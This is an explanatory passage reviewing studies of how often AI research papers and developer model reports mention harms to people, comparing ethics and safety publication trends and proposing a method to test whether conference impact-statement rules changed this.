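No published study appears to have tracked mentions of adverse impacts in ordinary AI papers from before the rules to the present. The closest is *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, November 2026), which used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. It looked for papers mainly about AI ethics, meaning harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and papers mainly about AI safety, defined narrowly as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems.

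Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%. The model also labeled whether each abstract mentioned any harm that AI causes to people or social groups, even in one sentence. References to "harmful content" or catastrophe in general did not count. Such harms appeared in 77.8% of ethics abstracts but only 11.3% of safety abstracts. A second language model's labels matched on 85% of papers, and where they differed, one of the researchers usually agreed with the first model's label.

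The growth of safety research has therefore added many papers about risk but relatively few that say whom AI might hurt. Among papers on interpretability, the largest safety topic, only 2% of abstracts mentioned harm to people. Silva and Oduro, who are especially concerned about racism, found that eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race and none named Black communities. They acknowledge that part of the gap exists because their definitions assign most work on social bias to ethics, though a safety paper could still have mentioned race in passing.

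Based on the published figures, ethics and safety papers whose abstracts mention a harm to people rose from about 3.6% of all accepted papers in 2020 to 5.4% in 2025. This rough estimate assumes that the share of abstracts mentioning harm stayed the same every year within each group. That share stayed near 11% for safety papers, but there is no yearly figure for ethics papers, so the rise could be larger or smaller.

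Even if the estimate is right, the rise comes from researchers who specialize in ethics or safety. Conference rules are mainly aimed at other researchers, who wrote roughly 91% of the papers, and the study did not check their abstracts for mentions of harm. The study also starts in 2020, the year of the first compulsory statement, so it has no earlier papers for comparison.

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched titles and abstracts from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the ACL conferences for keywords. They defined AI safety more broadly than Silva and Oduro did, including discrimination and false information. They found that the share of papers on safety grew from about 9% in 2022 to 12% in 2025, a much smaller relative increase than Silva and Oduro found. Estimates of how fast the field's interest in risk is growing depend heavily on which risks researchers count.

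Of roughly 18,000 papers from 2025, Chalkidis and Søgaard found only ten on threats to people's thinking or mental health. Two of these dealt with addiction to AI systems, and none with the loss of skills through relying on them. Members of the public had raised similar worries in the survey by Karamolegkou and colleagues, so there is a gap between public concerns and research topics, as there is with ethics statements.

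Company reports on new models suggest that rising public concern does not always lead to more discussion of harm. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model. Reporting on bias and environmental impact was sparse and declined over time. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped customers adopt the product or satisfied a regulation. This makes it slightly more plausible that the conferences contributed to the growth in ethics sections, although companies have commercial reasons for silence that most university researchers do not.

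Researchers could answer the main question with existing material. Birhane and colleagues have published their grading scheme, so another team could apply it to random samples of NeurIPS papers from before and after 2020. The team would need to read the full text and grade the required sections separately from the rest, to see whether authors had added a discussion or only moved it. It would need about 600 papers from each period to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5% in the share that mention a possible harm. It would also need a similar sample from a venue without such a requirement, to allow for the effect of large language models.
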